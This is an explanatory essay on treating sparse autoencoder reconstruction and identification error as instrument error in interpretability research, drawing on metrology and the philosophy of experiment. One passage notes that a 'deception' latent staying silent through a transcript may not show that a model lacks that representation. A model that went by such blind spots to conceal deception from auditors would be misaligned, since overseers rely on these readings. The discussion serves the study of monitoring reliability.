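# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction error as instrument error in interpretability

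## What a sparse autoencoder does and the ways it can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers look at which directions appear in the sum, name them ("French text", "legal language") and take the names as a description of what the larger network represents at that moment. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network through the parts and steps of its computation.

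SAEs have a short history in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) extracted a large number of readable directions from a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the architecture that current language models use. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) released SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so anyone can now download an SAE and use it to study these models.

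An SAE in this role is a measuring instrument. Its readings have errors because it reconstructs activations imperfectly and because its list of directions depends partly on settings the researcher chose.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called the activation, written $x$.

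Reading an activation one number at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Neurons respond to more than one property partly because the directions that represent those properties don't line up with individual neurons. If two properties are stored along perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron, rotating those directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both properties. No information is lost, and rotating back restores the original alignment. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, where individual coordinates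 have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could apply a linear transformation to such a space, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with different coordinates.

The deeper trouble is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network represents, such as "this text is French". On the usual hypothesis each feature has its own direction $f_j$, and the activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

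$$x = \sum_j a_j f_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0.$$

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many *almost* perpendicular ones. A network can use those if it tolerates some interference, where one feature being present makes others look faintly present.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how storing two features in one dimension can reduce error. The features are stored as $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The code fails only when both occur together and cancel. Its expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a code that stores one feature perfectly and drops the other. At $p = 0.01$, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing a dimension therefore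 causes little error when features are rare, but much more when they are common.

Elhage and colleagues observed this solution in small trained networks that had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always active, the networks stored only the two most important, but when each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over from these toy networks to real ones.

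Some information is lost when features share dimensions. For example, suppose three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A simple nonlinear readout can recover a feature exactly if it is the only one present, but if all three are present at equal strength, they sum to zero, and no method can distinguish that activation from one with no features present.

### From activation to latents and back

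If activations really are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to learn the directions from a large pile of activations. An SAE does this with two maps:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation, computes one weighted sum for each unit of the SAE, and applies a rule $\sigma$ that sets most of the sums to zero. This gives $z$, a long vector with few nonzero entries. The decoder then multiplies each entry $z_j$ by that unit's direction $d_j$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), sums the results, and adds $b$ back to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

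The units of the SAE are its latents. Many papers call them "features", which assumes that they match features of the network, the claim that most needs evidence. Because a latent may not match any feature, Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent".

The sparsity rule comes in several versions. In the oldest, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and training adds a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ on the total size of the latents. This penalty causes shrinkage, which means a latent comes out too small even when its direction is perfect. For example, if the right value of a latent is 5, the loss $(5 - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = 5 - \lambda/2$. TopK, which Gao and colleagues use, keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises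 the number of active latents instead of their size.

Training then minimises, over a great many activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(z),$$

where $S$ is whatever sparsity penalty the design has (zero for TopK). That is the whole objective. It contains no term for whether a latent means anything, or for whether the larger network makes any use of the direction. The hope is that a short and accurate description of the activations will turn out to be the network's own.

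### An example by hand

Take an activation with three numbers and an SAE with four latents, whose directions are

$$d_1 = (1,0,0), \quad d_2 = (0,1,0), \quad d_3 = (0,0,1), \quad d_4 = (0.6,\,0.8,\,0).$$

Let the offsets be zero, let the encoder use the same four directions as weights, and let TopK keep two latents.

The activation $x = (4, 3, 5)$ arrives. The encoder's four sums are 4, 3, 5 and $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$. The two largest belong to latents 3 and 4, so these fire, with values 5 and 4.8, and latents 1 and 2 go to zero. The decoder computes

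$$\hat{x} = 5\,d_3 + 4.8\,d_4 = (2.88,\; 3.84,\; 5).$$

The residual is the difference between the activation and its reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x} = (1.12, -0.84, 0)$. Its squared length is $1.2544 + 0.7056 = 1.96$. The activation's squared length is $16 + 9 + 25 = 50$, so the SAE has left out 3.9% of the activation's squared length.

If the activation changes slightly, to $x = (3, 4, 5)$, the sums become 3, 4, 5 and 5. Latents 3 and 4 fire again, both at 5. The reconstruction is $(3, 4, 5)$, and the residual is zero. The measurement may still be wrong, for reasons explained below.

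### The quantities that researchers report

Real SAEs are much larger, and researchers describe them with a handful of numbers. Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents: four in the example. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, train SAEs with 73,728 latents on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 32 for every dimension of the activation. The average number of latents that fire on a token is called $L_0$:

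$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z \rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries of $z$. It was two in the example. For most users of the Gemma 3 release, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 with an $L_0$ of roughly 30 to 60, so a typical reading accounts for a token with a few dozen latents out of a quarter of a million.

For the residual, the standard summary is the fraction of variance unexplained:

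$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. One minus FVU is the explained variance. An SAE that always returned the average would score an FVU of 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, call the variance that remains unexplained dark matter.

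The choice of denominator can change the score a lot. Some authors don't subtract $\bar{x}$ and instead divide by the squared length of the activation, as the hand example did. Suppose a layer produces only two activations, $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and an SAE returns their average, $(10, 0)$, for both. Its explained variance is zero because it captures none of the difference between them. But the squared residual is 1 and the squared length is 101, so dividing by squared length gives a score of 99%. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses the squared-length formula and, as is customary, calls the result explained variance, but says so clearly. It also has to exclude a few tokens, fewer than one in a thousand, whose enormous activations would otherwise have dominated the figure.

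Even after centring, FVU can understate errors in directions with little variance, because it weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, where a single direction holds 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

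FVU also ignores what the network does with the activation. To test that, researchers splice: they run the network with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and let the later layers carry on from there. Language models predict the next token, and cross-entropy (CE) measures how badly they do it. The splice cost is the rise in that loss:

$$\text{splice cost} = \text{CE}(\text{network run on } \hat{x}) - \text{CE}(\text{network run on } x).$$

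A small residual in a direction that later layers depend on can degrade the model's output much more than a large residual in a direction they ignore.

### Reconstruction error and identification error

All of these measures concern *reconstruction error*, which is what the SAE fails to rebuild. An SAE can also make an *identification error*, which means it rebuilds the activation from latents whose directions do not match the network's features or which fire on the wrong inputs.

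In the earlier example, $x = (3, 4, 5)$, the residual was zero. Suppose the network had built this activation from three features: "French" along $d_1$ with strength 3, "legal" along $d_2$ with strength 4, and "question" along $d_3$ with strength 5. The SAE activated latents 3 and 4 but not latents 1 and 2. Someone who had correctly labelled latent 1 as "French" would wrongly conclude that the network did not represent the text as French. Neither FVU nor the splice cost would detect this error, because the reconstruction is exact and the network runs on the same vector as before.

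The sparsity rule encourages this mistake. The true account needs three latents with a total size of 12, while the false one needs only two with a total size of 10, so both TopK and a size penalty favor the false one. However, latent 4 would be correct if the network had a single feature for French legal text, and the numbers would be the same.

A whole dataset is more informative than one activation. If French and legal text vary independently, many activations will look like $(4, 3, 5)$, which latent 4 fits imperfectly, so training somewhat favors separate latents. But good reconstruction over a dataset still does not determine a unique dictionary. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE allowed one active latent per token could place a latent at every point of the space. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly and with extreme sparsity, but would have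 found no structure. Lower FVU at the same $L_0$ is therefore weak evidence of better latents, particularly when the improvement came from a larger dictionary.

Delisle and Tan describe a less exotic case, with the one dominant direction they found in Qwen. A single latent that points along a direction can rebuild it. So can several latents that point partly along it, if their sideways components cancel. For instance,

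$$6 \times (1, 0) = 5 \times (0.6,\, 0.8) + 5 \times (0.6,\, -0.8).$$

TopK's loss is the same for both versions as long as each fits within the $k$ latents allowed, and there are infinitely many such combinations. A size penalty does distinguish them, because the total is 6 on the left and 10 on the right. The penalty favours the simple answer here but favoured the merged one in the French example, so neither TopK nor a size penalty is a safeguard in general.

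Shrinkage leaves a residual even when every latent has exactly the right direction and fires on exactly the right tokens. Neither a large FVU nor a small one proves whether the latents are right.

Anyone with access to the network can measure reconstruction error by subtracting $\hat{x}$ from $x$. Measuring identification error directly requires the true directions $f_j$ and their strengths on each token, which nobody knows for a real network. Researchers can specify both when they generate synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 known directions in synthetic activations, with some features far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered between 7% and 9% of the directions. Researchers can't directly measure whether the gap is as wide in a language model, so they rely on indirect evidence such as absorption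 and splitting. In absorption, a latent for a general concept can fail to activate where a more specific latent has replaced it. In splitting, several narrow latents can take the place of one broad latent from a smaller dictionary.

A fair objection to the idea of identification error is that it presupposes a correct answer. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and do not settle firmly on any. Some of what networks represent may not be a single direction at all. Shi and colleagues cite work in which days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, and an SAE will still return some set of latents for a circle. It may be meaningless to ask which of those latents are the true ones, but it still makes sense to ask whether a statement based on them is true.

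Researchers read latents to draw conclusions about what a model represents. Suppose an auditor finds a latent that fires on deceptive text, sees it stay silent through a long transcript, and concludes that the model was not representing deception. The concept could still be in the SAE's residual, or it could be spread over other latents with other labels even though FVU and splice cost are both low. Physicists with this sort of problem want a theory of the apparatus, meaning an account of how the instrument produces its readings that is good enough to bound their error. For SAEs, the question is whether current knowledge is enough to bound the error in a conclusion drawn from latents, given both the errors researchers can measure and the ones they can't.

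## What physicists and metrologists ask of an instrument

Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard procedure for working out how wrong a reading may be. *Evaluation of measurement data* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, 2008) sets out this procedure, which needs a formula that connects the result to everything that affects it. Scientists have often trusted instruments without such a formula, and philosophers of science disagree about what justified that trust.

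### Random error, systematic error and the uncertainty budget

Random error makes repeated readings of the same quantity scatter, and averaging more readings reduces its effect. Systematic error stays the same or varies predictably across readings, so averaging does not remove it.

JCGM treats a measurement as a function $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_N)$. $Y$ is the measurand, the quantity someone wants to know, and the $X_i$ are the quantities that go into computing it. Each input estimate $x_i$ has a standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$, expressed as a standard deviation. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the law of propagation of uncertainty gives the uncertainty of the result:

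$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 u^2(x_i).$$

Each derivative is the sensitivity of the result to one input.

Suppose someone measures a resistor with a voltmeter across it and an ammeter in the wire that feeds both the resistor and the voltmeter. The voltmeter reads 10 V with an uncertainty of 0.1 V, and the ammeter reads 1 mA with an uncertainty of 0.005 mA. Dividing voltage by current gives 10,000 Ω. An error of 0.1 V would shift this by 100 Ω and an error of 0.005 mA would shift it by 50 Ω, so the combined uncertainty is $\sqrt{100^2 + 50^2} \approx 112$ Ω.

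Now suppose the voltmeter has a resistance of 110,000 Ω. It draws 0.091 mA, which leaves 0.909 mA for the resistor, so the resistor's true value is 11,000 Ω. The first answer, 10,000 Ω, was too low by 1,000 Ω, about nine times its stated uncertainty. Taking more readings would only have made the experimenter more confident in that answer.

Someone who knows how voltmeters work can correct for this by using $R = V/(I - V/R_v)$, where $R_v$ is the voltmeter's resistance. The correction adds a third input, and the list of inputs with their effects is the uncertainty budget:

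| Input | Standard uncertainty | Where the figure comes from | Effect on $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.1 V | scatter of repeated readings | 121 Ω |
| Current | 0.005 mA | ammeter's calibration certificate | 60.5 Ω |
| Voltmeter's resistance | 2,200 Ω | manufacturer's specification | 22 Ω |
| Combined | | | 137 Ω |

The result is now 11,000 Ω with an uncertainty of 137 Ω. The first calculation's arithmetic was also correct, but its formula left out the voltmeter. JCGM warns that an unrecognised systematic effect contributes to the error of a result but cannot be included in its stated uncertainty.

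A trained SAE always returns the same latents for the same activation, so repeating the measurement produces no scatter and every error is systematic. Training new SAEs from other seeds does produce scatter. But JCGM points out that a random component of one measurement can become a systematic component of another that uses its result. Similarly, the seed's effect varies randomly across training runs but is the same for everyone who downloads a given released SAE. And if the sparsity rule causes the same error in every run, comparing seeds won't reveal it.

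An uncertainty budget for an SAE reading would also require a well-defined measurand, the quantity to be measured. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. Its temperature must be specified if its length is to be measured to the nearest micrometre, because the bar expands with heat, but not if the nearest millimetre is enough. The statement "The network represents this text as French" is closer to a length given without a temperature, because it doesn't specify how strongly the network must represent the property or whether later layers must use it.

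An uncertainty budget also requires $f$, the relation between the network's features and the latents. The encoder is known, but it only relates activations to latents, and the network's features are unknown. The propagation formula assumes that small input errors change the result roughly in proportion. Under TopK, however, a latent drops to zero as soon as $k$ others exceed it, so a tiny difference in the activation can change the reading from "French" to "not French".

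### Grounds for trust besides theory

Physicists rarely rely on a theory of the apparatus alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) lists strategies that Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, found experimenters using. One is to use an apparatus based on a well-corroborated theory, such as an electron microscope or a radio telescope. Another is calibration, in which experimenters check that a new spectrometer reproduces the Balmer series, a known set of hydrogen spectral lines, before trusting it on an unknown substance. Experimenters also rule out other explanations. Scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings argued that faulty telemetry, lightning, dust and the planet's environment could not have produced the signal.

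Sometimes the results make a malfunction implausible. Galileo's early telescope might have produced spurious spots of light near Jupiter, but it would be very strange for such spots to undergo eclipses and obey Kepler's third law. Franklin doesn't claim that any of these strategies, or any fixed combination of them, guarantees a correct result.

His statistical example applies directly to SAEs. In the 1960s particle physicists looked for new particles by plotting event counts against mass and searching for bumps. They informally accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which has a 0.27% probability of occurring by chance in a single bin. They raised the bar to four, or 0.0064%, after someone pointed out how many graphs physicists plotted each year. Searching 262,000 latents for one that responds to deceptive text likewise means running many tests. Even if none of the latents were related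 to deception, about 700 would pass a three-standard-deviation test by chance, and about 17 would pass at four.

Philosophers also distinguish the theory of the apparatus from the theory of the phenomenon under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* acknowledges that the two can't always be separated, and that this need not cast doubt on a result. They are hard to separate for SAEs, because the idea that activations are sums of a few directions is both a theory about networks and the reason for the instrument's design. If some features are not single directions, the theory of the phenomenon fails and the design loses its justification.

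### Microscopes and the value of intervening

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that observers can have good grounds for trusting an instrument even when their theory of it is wrong. His example was the light microscope. The physicist Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction, the bending of light around small structures, was important to how microscopes form images. This greatly changed the theory of the microscope, but biologists still believed what they had seen through it.

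Hacking gave two reasons why microscope users were entitled to trust what they saw. They could intervene on a cell, by injecting fluid or staining it, and check whether it changed as they predicted. They could also compare instruments. Ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, among others, all show the same pattern of dots, the "dense bodies" in certain cells. These instruments work by different physical processes and have different systematic errors, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern.

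Hacking seems right about microscopes, even though it takes some theory to know that two of them are relevantly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection and still sides with him. One needs to know only that electrons and light are different enough that the two microscopes won't produce the same errors, which takes much less than a full theory of either instrument.

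The equivalent claim is harder to make about SAEs. Two SAEs trained with different seeds have the same objective and sparsity rule, so they can share a bias. If TopK favours a merged "French legal text" latent over separate French and legal-text latents, both SAEs may learn the merged one, and their agreement would reflect that bias. A linear probe, which is a classifier trained here to separate French from non-French activations, is a better second instrument. It uses the same activations as the SAEs, but it has no sparsity rule and learns from labels that people supply.

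Researchers can also intervene on a latent by raising its value and observing the network's output. If the output changes as predicted, that is evidence that the latent's direction has the expected effect. It is much weaker evidence that the concept is absent when the latent is inactive, because raising the value does not test whether the latent activates on every text where the concept is present.

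Direct inspection can't settle the matter. Hacking, in *Microscopes*, describes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that we see through some telescopes but not through microscopes. We could travel to Jupiter and look at its moons, but nobody can shrink to the size of a paramecium to check what the microscope showed. Nor can anyone look directly at the features inside a network to check what a sparse autoencoder showed.

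### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, thinks that checks like Franklin's cannot settle a real dispute. Experimenters trust a result if it comes from a good instrument, but they judge the instrument by whether it gives correct results. When nobody has observed the phenomenon before, they have no independent way to check either one. Collins calls this the experimenters' regress. He holds that scientific communities escape it by negotiation, and that careers, interests and the prospects for future work decide the outcome, rather than a reasoned judgment of the evidence.

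Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves. The physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with a new kind of apparatus, but six other experiments found nothing. Weber's critics tested their detectors by injecting acoustic pulses of known energy. Collins objects that a surrogate signal gives no independent reason to think an instrument would respond properly to the real signal.

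Franklin replies that the community's judgment was reasonable even though no formal rule required it. The critics' detectors found the injected pulses, but Weber's analysis procedure missed them, whether he or the critics ran it. The critics exchanged data and programs, and when they ran Weber's preferred algorithm on their own data, they still saw no waves. Weber had also admitted a programming error that created false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between data sets recorded four hours apart.

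Franklin has the stronger argument in this case, mostly because Weber's procedure failed so many different tests. Collins is still right that an acoustic pulse is not a gravitational wave. Missing a strong, known pulse is good reason to doubt a procedure, but a procedure that detects the pulse may still miss a real wave. The directions that researchers plant in synthetic activations serve the same purpose as these pulses. If an SAE fails to recover them, there is less reason to trust it, but recovering them shows only that the SAE works if real features resemble the planted ones.

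Adjusting an instrument until its output looks right also leads to the regress. Giacomo Morpurgo, a physicist searching for fractional electric charges, first measured charges that varied continuously. He moved the plates of his apparatus further apart, got whole multiples of the electron's charge, and concluded that the apparatus was now working. Franklin defends him because decades of earlier experiments had already established that charge comes in whole units. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas stopped looking for systematic errors once their value for the electron's gyromagnetic ratio matched their theory, but later repetitions of the experiment gave a different value. Someone who varies an SAE's size and sparsity until the latents look sensible is doing the same thing as these physicists, but without a body of independent measurements comparable to the one that supported Morpurgo's result.

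### Thermometers without a standard

Early thermometry faced the same problem, as the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Checking whether mercury expands evenly with temperature means plotting its volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault settled for testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers to mercury ones, though it didn't prove them right. The test required no theory of heat.

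SAE researchers can run Regnault's test, which checks whether instruments of the same type agree with one another, because they can train as many SAEs as they can afford. As with Regnault's thermometers, passing the test would show that the SAEs are consistent, but not that they are accurate.

Calibration involves theory even when trusted standards exist. The philosopher Eran Tal argues in *Calibration* (2017) that calibrating an instrument means modelling it. Metrologists represent how the instrument, the standard and the environment interact, and check that the model's predictions hold within the stated uncertainties. A table of readings against known values is useful only if we assume something about where else it applies. A latent that passes a test on news articles may therefore be of little use on source code, unless we have reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

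### Learned instruments

Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, takes up the comparison with thermometers. Different thermometers may rely on expansion, electrical resistance or infrared radiation, but their designers fix in advance what they are to measure, and people treat them as measuring the same thing because they agree up to calibration and noise. A learned model acquires its way of turning observations into numbers from its training data and objective, and many different ways can score equally well. Žliobaitė therefore asks for measurement stability. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two models that the same training procedure could legitimately have produced, their measurements should agree on every observation $o$ in every context $c$ that leaves the measured quantity unchanged:

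$$m_1(o, c) \approx m_2(o, c).$$

Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer temperature from partly different sets of air-quality sensors. On data from a later period, the models had similar errors, calibration and tolerance of noise. But their disagreement varied systematically with the true temperature, so the choice of model affected the reading in a way that noise would not explain.

This is a small experiment, and Žliobaitė chose the sensors so that the models would rely on different evidence. It shows that equally accurate models can give different readings, but not how often they do. SAEs are probably more prone to this problem, because the temperature models at least trained on recorded temperatures, whereas an SAE trains only to reconstruct activations and has no correct features to compare its own against.

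Žliobaitė's definition compares measurements, so the conclusions must be stable but the internal representations may differ. For example, two SAEs may split French text among quite different latents and still both support the conclusion that a passage is French.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six failures from a research programme on how language models refuse requests. In each one, a faulty measurement returned a believable number instead of an obvious error. The instruments were other tools for studying the inside of language models, not SAEs, but one of the failures clearly shows what a theory of the apparatus can do.

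Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know which components of the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct contribute to a direction associated with refusal. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the separate contributions, divided by the total, should sum to 1. They summed to 3.05, but the automatic check passed because it only required a sum of at least 0.90. The sum was wrong because OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the stream, and the calculation had used the outputs before rescaling. Including the rescaling brought the sum to 0.9999. It also raised the share attributed to the MLP layers from 0.23 to 0.384, so the error had distorted the comparison between components as well as the total.

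This mistake came to light because the contributions had to sum to 1. There is no such check on SAE latents. The residual is computed by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation, so the reconstruction and residual would sum exactly to the activation even if every latent were wrong.

In another of the six failures, Reblitz-Richardson measured how far various directions lay within a subspace built from moral content, at one token position in the same model. Directions derived from moral content should have scored high, but they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score at that position therefore could not show that anything was missing, because the test also gave low scores to content known to be present.

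Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that this evidence comes from a single programme, that each failure appeared in only one or two of four models, and that the paper can report only the failures that someone caught.

### What would justify trust in an SAE reading

Testing can bound an error rate without a theory. Reblitz-Richardson uses the rule of three, by which zero failures in $n$ independent trials puts the true failure rate below about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. If a latent fires on all 300 texts that contain a concept, its miss rate is probably below 1%. The bound applies only to texts drawn in the same way as those 300, and it holds only if the people who labelled them knew when the network represented the concept, not just when the text contained it.

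Taken together, these sources suggest that someone who draws a conclusion from an SAE should be able to offer some of the following:

- A statement of the conclusion precise enough to be false, including what would count as the network representing the concept.
- Tests on known cases similar to the ones in question. For a claim of absence these are indispensable, since silence means little from a latent that may also stay silent when the concept is present.
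- A successful prediction of what changing the latent does to the network's behaviour.
- Agreement with a method that is likely to make different mistakes. A second SAE of the same design counts for less than a probe trained on labelled examples.
- The same conclusion from SAEs with other seeds and dictionary sizes. If they disagree, the conclusion depends on the choice of SAE. If they agree, they may still share an error.
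- A theory of how the network's features turn into latents, with a size for each source of error. Only this would let someone calculate the uncertainty of a conclusion in a situation unlike any they had tested.

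## How much of the activation the dictionary leaves out

Residuals are easy to measure, and in current SAEs they are substantial. Delisle and Tan ran 44 publicly released SAEs on Wikipedia text and found that the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) ranged from 5% to 42%. The table gives some of these results, mostly from middle layers. Gemma Scope is Google's 2024 release for its Gemma 2 models, and Llama Scope covers Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

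| Release | Model and layer | Latents | $L_0$ | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 22 | 16.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 16,384 | 61 | 12.4% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 42 | 24.5% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 38 | 21.3% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 74 | 17.7% |
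| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32,768 | 32 | 37.1% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 32,768 | 32 | 17.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-2, layer 8 | 131,072 | 32 | 14.6% |

In Gemma 3 1B, quadrupling the number of latents lowered the FVU from 12.4% to 11.3%. Roughly tripling the number of active latents ($L_0$) lowered it from 16.6% to 12.4% without enlarging the dictionary. But raising $L_0$ is useful only up to a point, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $L_0$ approaches the number of dimensions. The FVU also varied with depth. With 65,536 latents and about 60 active, it was 5.0% at layer 7 and 17.1% at layer 22.

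The residual also depends on the text the SAE was trained on. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15–20% more variance than the matching Gemma Scope SAEs at every $L_0$. An FVU measured on Wikipedia therefore poorly predicts the FVU on other text, such as source code.

### The scaling law and its floor

In 2024 two laboratories trained very large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, but Gao and colleagues at OpenAI point out that only 12 million of those were alive, meaning they fired at least once in 10 million tokens. In Gao and colleagues' own trials, up to 90% of latents were dead. They fixed most of this by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the reconstruction error. In their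 largest SAE for GPT-4, only 7% of latents were dead.

They then fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active $k$. The data came from SAEs of many sizes at one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They rescaled every activation to length one before training, and the loss $L$ is the FVU of these rescaled activations:

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-r(k)} + B(k),$$

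$$A(k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}, \qquad r(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k, \qquad B(k) = e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, the irreducible loss, does not depend on $n$. With 32 active latents the formula becomes

$$L = 1.49\,n^{-0.163} + 0.199.$$

The formula gives a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 42% at 131,072 latents and 30% at 16.8 million. Its first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but no dictionary of any size would get below a floor of 19.9%. Halving the first term takes about 71 times as many latents, so getting from 30% to 25% would require about 1.2 billion latents. Allowing 128 active latents makes the first term fall faster, but only lowers the floor to 17.7%.

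Part of the improvement from a larger $n$ arises because each active latent carries more information about the activation. Naming one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, while naming one out of 16.8 million takes 24. Gao and colleagues say this makes comparing errors across dictionary sizes unfair.

They did not expect an irreducible term at first, but including it made the fits much better. They suggest that activations contain some other kind of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. An SAE's error on noise would fall so slowly that it would look constant.

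The floor can't be a true limit, though, because an infinitely wide SAE could place a latent at every point of the space. This has no practical importance, since covering a space with thousands of dimensions would take a number of latents exponential in the dimension. But it does mean that $B(k)$ describes the range of sizes that people have trained, and extrapolating far beyond that range is risky. The law for one GPT-4 layer also isn't universal. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as latents are added.

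Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted the law separately at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. They attribute the differences between layers to geometry. Activations may lie near a curved surface within the full space, and an SAE has to approximate that surface with straight directions. The surface's most important properties are its intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways to move along it) and its curvature. These and two related measures predicted better than a layer's depth alone how quickly error falls with dictionary size.

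Since many properties change together from layer to layer, Zaher and colleagues also built 150 synthetic surfaces on which they could vary dimension and curvature independently. Intrinsic dimension controlled how fast the error fell, while curvature controlled the error that remained at the largest size. This is good evidence that curvature can produce a floor. The evidence that it does so in Gemma is weaker, because most layers have SAEs in only two shared widths, which are too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. Only a handful of layers had enough widths to fit a floor, and in those layers the floors followed the predicted order.

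### When new latents go to old features

Falling error would be less reassuring if new latents did not each represent a new feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) describe how this might happen in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A feature manifold is a feature with many possible values, such as the circle of weekdays.

Their model treats training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens, the SAE gives it $n_i$ latents, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on that feature. An ideal SAE then minimises

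$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The sum is valid only if each latent is used for a single feature and different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both conditions.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each, so an SAE with $N$ latents learns the $N$ most common features. If frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $i$ is the feature's rank, the total loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, the kind of power law researchers observe. This account also fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

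When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of latents, each firing on a shorter arc. They call this tiling. If the loss on such a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents and $\beta$ is small, an SAE can keep improving by tiling the feature more finely.

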